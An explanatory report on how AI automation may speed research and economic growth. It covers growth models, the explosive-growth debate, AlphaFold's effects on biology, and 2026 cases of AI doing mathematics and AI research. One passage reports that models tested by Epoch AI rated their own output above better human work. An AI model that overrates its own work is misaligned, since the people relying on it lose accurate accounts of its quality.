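| Share of human research tasks that AI takes over | Maximum speed of research |
|---|---|
| None | 2.25 times |
| 25% | 4 times |
| 50% | 9 times |
| 90% | 225 times |

To make research ten times as fast, AI would have to take over slightly more than half of human research tasks, however capable it was. If it took over more, it could be much less capable. At 80 per cent of tasks, machines about ten times as productive as today's would be enough. The share will vary between fields, because pure mathematics and software design consist almost entirely of thinking, while drug development and particle physics depend on experiments.

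Benjamin Jones also warns of a "double bottleneck", in which fields where research remains slow will hold back the economy even if research in other fields speeds up. Because he holds existing knowledge fixed, his analysis covers only the initial speed-ups, which would fade if ideas became harder to find.

His main evidence for σ = 0.5 is a 2019 study he co-wrote, which covered hundreds of scientific and technological fields. It estimated the elasticity from differences among people who work together, so it shows how much a strong colleague can make up for a weak one. Machines may not combine with people in the same way. He also argues, more directly, that a computer can do in a minute a regression that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economists' understanding of the economy has not advanced at anything like that rate.

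### From 2.5 per cent growth to a singularity

Jones and Tonetti extend the argument to the whole economy, starting with the past. They had ChatGPT's Deep Research tool list the tasks in several US industries and estimate when machines took them over, an exercise they call a "heroic measurement". They conclude that machines have improved at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people at the same kind of task. Most of the benefit came from moving more tasks to machines. If automation had stopped in 1950, total factor productivity in private business would have grown 87 per cent less between then and 2023.

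Their forecast adds a feedback loop in which new ideas improve machines, and machines take over more tasks in production and research. This raises output, a constant share of which funds the search for more ideas. In the draft of 29 March 2026, if AI continues the pattern of private business, growth rises from 2 per cent to only 2.5 per cent by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13 per cent above the old trend. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6 per cent by 2030, approaches 10 per cent by 2040 and becomes infinite around 2060. If people must always do some essential tasks, however, growth in both cases eventually falls towards 0.5 per cent a year, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people improve.

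The two forecasts fall on either side of the condition for explosive growth. Jones and Tonetti set λ at 1 and, based on the work of Bloom and colleagues, φ at −2, so growth explodes only if η exceeds 3. Their other assumptions imply an η of about 2.9 in the private business case and 6.2 in the computer case. In the private business case, η is so close to 3 that growth would eventually rise to 19 per cent a year, though very slowly. A small change in assumptions would therefore make this forecast explosive, even though it looks like business as usual for decades.

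*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) presents a model that produces a singularity within six years. The model has several research sectors, and progress in one makes research in the others more productive. Better AI software, for example, could help engineers design better chips, which then run more AI. Higher output also pays for more research. Together, these effects can overcome diminishing returns in each sector.

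| | Jones and Tonetti | Davidson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| **Speed of automation** | Gradual, matched to the past of private business or computers | AI does all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors |
| **Substitution between tasks** | σ = 0.3 | Bottlenecks leave the result standing if automation spreads fast enough |
| **Feedback between sectors** | None, because there is one stock of ideas for the whole economy | Research sectors speed each other up |
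| **Diminishing returns** | φ = −2 for the whole economy | Simulation calibrated to trends in AI progress |

The speed of automation probably matters most. Jones and Tonetti ask how long machines will take to reach the last human tasks. Davidson and colleagues ask what follows once AI does all software research, so their six years begin at a point that Jones and Tonetti's model may take decades to reach. Substitution matters too. When the elasticity of substitution (σ) is well below one, the people who do the other 95 per cent of the work would normally hold back growth, so the result depends on automation continuing to spread.

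### Replies on both sides

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that Jones and Tonetti's model contains little that is specific to AI. In the model, new ideas improve machines across all tasks in a fixed pattern, but when a task becomes a bottleneck, the reward for automating it rises, so firms would direct their research there. The model has no separate loop in which AI improves AI, and no digital workers whose numbers could grow quickly. It also keeps φ and λ fixed, although AI may well change how scientists find and combine earlier work.

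The point about incentives is good, but incentives don't guarantee success, since some tasks have stayed slow for a long time despite high rewards for speeding them up. Coey also concedes that extensions are easier to suggest than to build. Davidson and colleagues have built one, the separate loop for AI.

Jones and Tonetti's figures have also changed between drafts. Coey, writing in early March, quotes figures that put output only 4 per cent higher by 2040, with an explosion becoming detectable some time after 2100. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post from July, quotes growth of 13 per cent by 2040 in the fastest scenario. The blogger expects at least 30 per cent by then, believing that automation will come sooner than Jones and Tonetti assume.

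In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, a report for the research group Epoch AI, Trammell (2026) raises a newer objection to the explosive forecasts, arguing that research can run in parallel only up to a limit. In the usual formula, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion however many there are already. But no number of engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to design, install and test each improvement before they can build on it. AI research has the same problem, since some computations must wait for the results of earlier ones and a million AI researchers have to avoid repeating each other's work.

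Better tools, such as accurate simulators or software that coordinates teams of AI agents, can raise the limit. If the limit rises at least as fast as the number of machine researchers, the usual forecast holds. If it rises more slowly, but still faster than technology as a whole advances, growth explodes later. If better tools only sustain ordinary exponential growth, automated research may raise the growth rate without making it accelerate indefinitely. Trammell still thinks automating research will probably produce an explosion, but he thinks nobody can predict its date from past trends alone. He suggests giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same research problem for a fixed time to see when extra agents stop helping.

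In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) make a rough estimate of whether AI helps AI research enough for progress to accelerate without more people or computing power. They measure AI with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, and calculate that this would happen if each extra point made AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. From reports of how much AI helps engineers, they estimate that the current figure is around 9 per cent and rising. They also warn that AI could improve rapidly at the narrow task of making AI software more efficient without improving as fast at other valuable work. Progress could then accelerate inside AI companies with much less effect on the rest of the economy.

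## 2021 to 2026: what happened where researchers used AI

Forecasts of AI's effect on growth depend on numbers that economists mostly have to assume, especially how much research speeds up when one of its steps takes far less time and money. In biology, economists can now measure some of this. Determining a protein's shape had taken months of laboratory work. AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system, gave biologists free predictions of these shapes, and several studies have tracked what the biologists did next.

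### Predicting the shapes of proteins

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does in the cell and which drugs can bind to it. Biologists can read the order of the amino acids cheaply from DNA, but finding the shape by experiment takes months or years and can cost $100,000 or more. As a result, they have worked out only about 130,000 distinct structures since the 1970s, while databases hold hundreds of millions of sequences.

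AlphaFold predicts a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence. It compares the sequence with related ones from many organisms to find statistical patterns that show which amino acids probably lie close together in the folded protein. Every two years, research groups compete to predict structures that laboratories have solved but not yet published. Until 2016 the winners rarely averaged more than 40 points out of 100. AlphaFold2 averaged nearly 90 in 2020, a score that the assessors had long treated as matching the accuracy of experiments.

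In July 2021 DeepMind released AlphaFold's code and 365,000 predicted protein structures, including those of almost all human proteins. A year later the free database held more than 200 million. Hill and Stein (*How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, 2026) treat the release as a natural experiment, an event that researchers didn't arrange and that affects some cases much more than others. The leap in accuracy surprised the field, and the release added far more information about some proteins than about others.

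Hill and Stein studied about 570,000 well-documented proteins. Only 8 per cent had an experimental structure before AlphaFold's release, and a prediction added little for those. It gave researchers new information about the remaining "unsolved" proteins, although many of these had a close relative with a known structure. If AlphaFold mattered, research on the unsolved proteins should have grown faster after 2021 than research on the solved ones.

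Solved proteins had already attracted 9 to 18 times as many papers per protein as unsolved ones, so Hill and Stein compared growth rates. If papers on solved proteins rise by 10 per cent and papers on unsolved proteins by 32 per cent, the relative increase for unsolved proteins is 20 per cent (1.32 / 1.10 = 1.20). The method assumes that the number of papers on each group would have grown at the same rate without AlphaFold, as it roughly did before 2021.

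### Experiments continued

Laboratories continued to deposit new structures in the Protein Data Bank, the public archive, at about the same rate, and leading journals continued to publish them, although the most obvious prediction was that biologists would stop doing experiments that a computer had made unnecessary. More than 60 per cent of the deposits in early 2024 used data that researchers had collected after the release, so the laboratories were not just finishing old projects.

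Researchers began to use AlphaFold to help with these experiments. In X-ray crystallography, the most common method, they fire X-rays at a crystal of the protein and work backwards from the resulting pattern to the protein's shape. This is much easier if they can start from a similar structure, which used to mean one that somebody had already solved. For proteins with no known relative, the share of X-ray structures that used such a starting point rose by 21 percentage points, from just under half. By early 2024, researchers using this technique on a protein without a close relative started from an AlphaFold prediction more than half the time.

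Researchers have good reasons to keep experimenting. Hill and Stein cite a comparison of around 100 structures in which about 10 per cent of the amino acids that AlphaFold had placed "very confidently" were meaningfully out of position. AlphaFold also usually predicts a protein's default shape, while a biologist may need to know how the shape changes when a drug binds. But specialists may also simply prefer to carry on with the work they trained for. Leading journals still publish the results, which suggests that other scientists value them, but doesn't prove that the experiments are worth their cost.

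### More basic research, but no more drug research

Basic research shifted towards the newly revealed proteins. Research on unsolved proteins grew by 16 to 25 per cent relative to research on solved ones, excluding papers that report structures. The range depends on how Hill and Stein counted papers about several proteins. By 2024 the gap was 35 to 40 per cent.

The biochemist Andrea Pauli studies how sperm and egg fuse in zebrafish. Her group knew of an essential protein on the egg but not how it recognised sperm. Another protein, Tmem81, had no known role in reproduction, but its AlphaFold structure led the group to suspect that it was part of a sperm complex that recognises the egg. Further experiments supported the idea.

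The result holds up fairly well. Papers on unsolved proteins cite AlphaFold about 50 per cent more often than papers on solved ones, so an unrelated event in 2021 is less likely to have caused the shift. When Hill and Stein also counted a protein as solved if the structure of a fairly distant relative was known, the effect fell to between 7 and 17 per cent but remained statistically significant.

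The effect is relative, however, and does not show how much total research grew. The figures above imply that unsolved proteins accounted for roughly half of papers before the release. If a 20 per cent increase in work on them were entirely additional, total research would have grown by about 10 per cent. If biologists switched from familiar to unfamiliar proteins, the total might not have grown at all. Such a switch could still be valuable, but a growth model would count it differently.

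Hill and Stein found no comparable shift in early drug research. They counted published tests of whether small molecules bind to each protein, an early step in finding a drug, and saw no significant relative increase for unsolved proteins. The estimate is imprecise. Only 1 per cent of the proteins had any such tests, and drug companies keep many of their results secret.

Hill and Stein think the more likely explanation is that researchers must first find out what the unfamiliar proteins do and whether they contribute to disease, though they call this speculative. They doubt that biologists had already solved the structures of the proteins that matter for medicine, because approved drugs act on only about 15 per cent of the 4,500 or so proteins that might be suitable targets. The need to study the unfamiliar proteins first would be a bottleneck of the kind that growth economists describe.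 It may be temporary, since basic research linking these proteins to disease has increased.

*AI in Science: Emerging evidence from AlphaFold 2* (Ampudia Vicente and Richardson, 2025), a study for the Innovation Growth Lab, largely supports the view that AlphaFold complements experiments. It found that researchers who built on AlphaFold deposited 45 to 49 per cent more structures than other structural biologists, and that their structures were more novel. It also found more patent citations to work linked to AlphaFold, which is a more hopeful sign for applications. But early users may simply be more innovative or better funded.

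### Does AlphaFold lead to new ground?

Mohnen and Gans (2026), in *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge*, reach a less encouraging conclusion about exploration. They used about 530,000 proteins to test the idea, from Gans's earlier models, that AI can encourage incremental research. They compared the proteins by how much of each protein's structure AlphaFold could predict with high confidence.

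For proteins that AlphaFold covered fully, deposits of experimental structures rose by 41 per cent, and follow-up deposits on already solved proteins rose by 64 per cent. The number of first structures of unsolved proteins did not increase, and those that laboratories produced tended to be closer to known structures. Researchers more often showed a familiar protein in a new shape or bound to another molecule, and less often found a new kind of fold.

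Some of this is compatible with Hill and Stein's results. Mohnen and Gans count experimental structures, while the increase in research on unfamiliar proteins comes from papers on other subjects, such as protein function. A biologist with a usable predicted structure can study a new protein without first determining its structure experimentally.

Other findings make it unclear whether AlphaFold has moved experimenters towards or away from the proteins it predicts well. Hill and Stein found that AlphaFold's average confidence in the proteins experimenters deposited fell slightly, whereas a strong move towards well-predicted proteins should have raised it. They also cite a 2026 study by Qian in which researchers moved away from the best-predicted proteins within narrow classes. This matters for later AI systems too, because they learn from the structures that laboratories deposit. Mohnen and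 Gans point out that a laboratory bears the cost of solving a remote protein but captures little of its value as training data.

### More papers, narrower topics

Cause and effect are much harder to establish for science as a whole than for AlphaFold, because researchers have to compare people and papers that use AI with those that don't.

*Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison. Hao, Xu and colleagues used a language model to classify 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences, published between 1980 and 2025, by title and abstract. They identified 310,957 papers that used AI, or 0.75 per cent. The method did not depend on choosing the right terms in advance, as the keyword search in the 2018 working paper by Cockburn and colleagues did, and its classifications agreed well with those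 of expert readers.

Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who did not and received 4.84 times as many citations. Junior scientists who used it took an average of 7.3 years to lead a project, compared with 8.7 years for those who did not.

These gaps probably overstate what AI does for a scientist. Someone who publishes a lot has more chances to use AI at least once. If 1 per cent of papers used AI at random, a scientist with 100 papers would have a 63 per cent chance of counting as an AI user, compared with 10 per cent for a scientist with 10 papers. Hao and colleagues still found an advantage when they compared scientists with similar early careers, but acknowledge that they cannot fully establish causation.

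To measure how widely papers ranged across topics, Hao and colleagues used software to turn each paper into a point in a space of 768 dimensions, where papers on similar subjects lie close together. They then took batches of papers and measured the distance from the centre of each batch to its farthest paper. This distance was 4.63 per cent shorter for AI papers than for others. It depends on a single outlying paper in each batch, but a second measure, of how evenly papers were spread across topics, also showed AI papers to be more concentrated.

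Hao and colleagues found that AI papers cover less ground than other papers, which they describe as a contraction of science's focus. Fewer than one paper in a hundred uses AI, so the range of science as a whole can hardly have changed, but the concern is that it could narrow if AI becomes normal. AI papers cluster where data are plentiful, and papers that build on the same AI paper cite one another 22 per cent less often, which suggests that many groups are working separately on the same popular problems. Bianchini and colleagues found a milder version of this pattern in the health sciences.

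How researchers use AI may matter more than whether they use it. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) reports that AI papers score higher overall on citations and on two kinds of novelty, new combinations of knowledge and new objects of study. But papers that only apply AI as a tool tend to have less novel objects of study. This difference resembles the one between opening new problems and automating existing research, and most of the evidence so far suggests that ordinary tool use does the latter.

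### Inside projects and firms

Hao and colleagues also found that teams using AI were smaller. These teams averaged 1.99 junior scientists, compared with 2.89 in other teams, while the difference in established scientists was much smaller. This matches Cockburn and colleagues' warning that AI might reduce the training of specialists.

Grant proposals show the opposite pattern in team size. Hosseinioun, Uzzi and Fosse (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Science*, examined funded and unfunded proposals to a large international funding agency. Projects with AI had larger teams, spent a larger share of their budgets on people and took on a wider range of tasks. Their scientific results were only modestly better, and the gains were concentrated among the most successful projects. The researchers interpret this as a reorganisation of research that has not yet made it more efficient, as often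 happens with general purpose technologies. Both studies may be right about team size in their own samples, because a proposal describes work that a team wants funded, while a published paper lists the people who did the work.

The most direct test of the thesis in companies is *Artificial intelligence as a complement to other innovation activities*, by Arenas Díaz, Piva and Vivarelli (2026). They reasoned that if AI makes research more productive, firms that adopt it should later invest more in research. In a survey of about 1,000 Spanish manufacturers, 22 per cent used AI in 2018. Four years later, these firms were about 10 percentage points more likely to do research and development than similar firms without AI, and about 9 points more likely to buy equipment for improving their products. Both links were clear only in large firms, and the link with research appeared mainly in high-technology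 industries.

This is rather weak evidence that AI is a method of invention. The main comparison doesn't adjust for each firm's research spending in 2018, so research-minded firms may simply have adopted AI sooner. Only 17 firms started or stopped using AI between 2018 and 2022, too few for a useful before-and-after comparison. The survey's definition of AI includes automatically guided vehicles, although Cockburn and colleagues gave autonomous vehicles as an example of a technology that is not a method of invention. Research spending is also an input, and it can rise or fall without the number of discoveries doing the same.

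A widely cited 2024 paper about AI in a materials laboratory no longer counts as evidence. MIT disowned the paper, by a former doctoral student, and stated in *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025) that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data".

### When AI does the research itself

These studies mainly concern tools that classify or predict. By 2026, AI systems could also try out ideas, write programs, check the results and start again.

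In August 2026, Anthropic reported that Jarred Sumner, a staff member who is not a mathematician, had asked an unreleased version of Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the zeta function, which is closely connected to prime numbers. Claude tried 650 ideas, all of which failed. Sumner told it to try again, and it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 copies of itself. It found a new bound related to the zeta function but did not prove the hypothesis. A proof of the hypothesis, made with AI, followed in November.

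In October 2026, an internal Claude model found the core of a new algorithm for the 3-SAT problem with no human input, as Anthropic (October 2026) reported in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*. The problem is to decide whether any choice of values for a set of true-or-false variables satisfies a list of conditions, each involving three of the variables. Checking every choice for n variables takes 2^n steps. Faster methods existed, but according to the Exponential Time Hypothesis, every method's running time must grow exponentially with n. The new algorithm's running time grows more slowly, so the hypothesis is false. OpenAI released its own refutation with a machine-checked proof the same month, and researchers posted simpler proofs within days, as Lance Fortnow (October 2026) described in *The Exponential Time Refutation*. Many arguments that other problems are hard depended on the hypothesis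 and have lost that support.

Here AI is doing more than ranking candidates for people to test. But mathematics is an unusually favourable field, because it needs no laboratory and a computer can check a complete formal proof. The success therefore fits the forecasts in which research speeds up most where it consists almost entirely of thinking, but we can infer much less from it about biology.

AI research lies in between, since it involves both thinking and costly experiments. OpenAI (November 2026), in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, estimated that in October its agents completed without help 46 per cent of the tasks from its researchers that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. Success rates ranged from 79 per cent for monitoring training runs to 25 per cent for writing code that serves models. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI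 is accelerating its own work* that the company's agents were producing more than three days of research output for each day its human researchers worked.

These figures do not mean that OpenAI makes discoveries three or four times as fast. Suppose a project consists of equal tasks done one after another, agents finish 46 per cent of them instantly, and people do the rest at their old speed. The project goes 1.9 times as fast, up from 1.3 times at the March rate. The real effect could be smaller, because people have to check the work and experiments still take time, or larger, because agents can try many things that nobody would have had time for. Researchers also choose which tasks to hand over, so some of the improvement may come from choosing better.

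In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks drawn from its own work and graded the results by hand. No model met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on any task. In research tasks the models reused existing ideas, relied on first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also rated their own output above better human work.

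Agrawal and colleagues assume that people will still have to supply judgment, by which they mean something close to recognising which finding matters. Epoch AI's results support that assumption for open-ended research in 2026, but it already looks doubtful in mathematics, where a proof either works or doesn't.

### The slow road to a product

Atomwise, the start-up that Cockburn and colleagues used as their opening example, later showed that neural networks can find promising molecules. In *AI is a viable alternative to high throughput screening* (2024), the company described 318 projects in which its system chose molecules for laboratory tests. The system found new active compounds in every major area of medicine, including for proteins with no previously known binding molecules. These compounds are only starting points for drugs, however. Atomwise was founded in 2012 and did not name its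 first candidate for clinical development until 2023.

Rentosertib, a treatment for lung scarring that Insilico Medicine found with AI, has reached a Phase 3 trial, the large final test before approval. The company gave the first patient a dose on 9 September 2026. In *Insilico Medicine Doses First Patient in GENESIS-IPF-3* (September 2026), it called this the first Phase 3 trial of a drug from generative AI. The lead investigator expects approval to take another three to four years if things go well. AI may have shortened the search for the molecule, but doctors still have to test it in patients and wait for the results.

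With delays like these, national statistics for 2026 would show little of AI's effect on medicine even if that effect turns out to be large. They also show little other effect of AI on productivity. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026), the economist Jason Furman estimates that building data centres has so far raised US GDP by about 0.3 per cent. That increase comes from spending on AI, not from AI's discoveries, and Furman calls the signs of productivity gains "debatable and not large".
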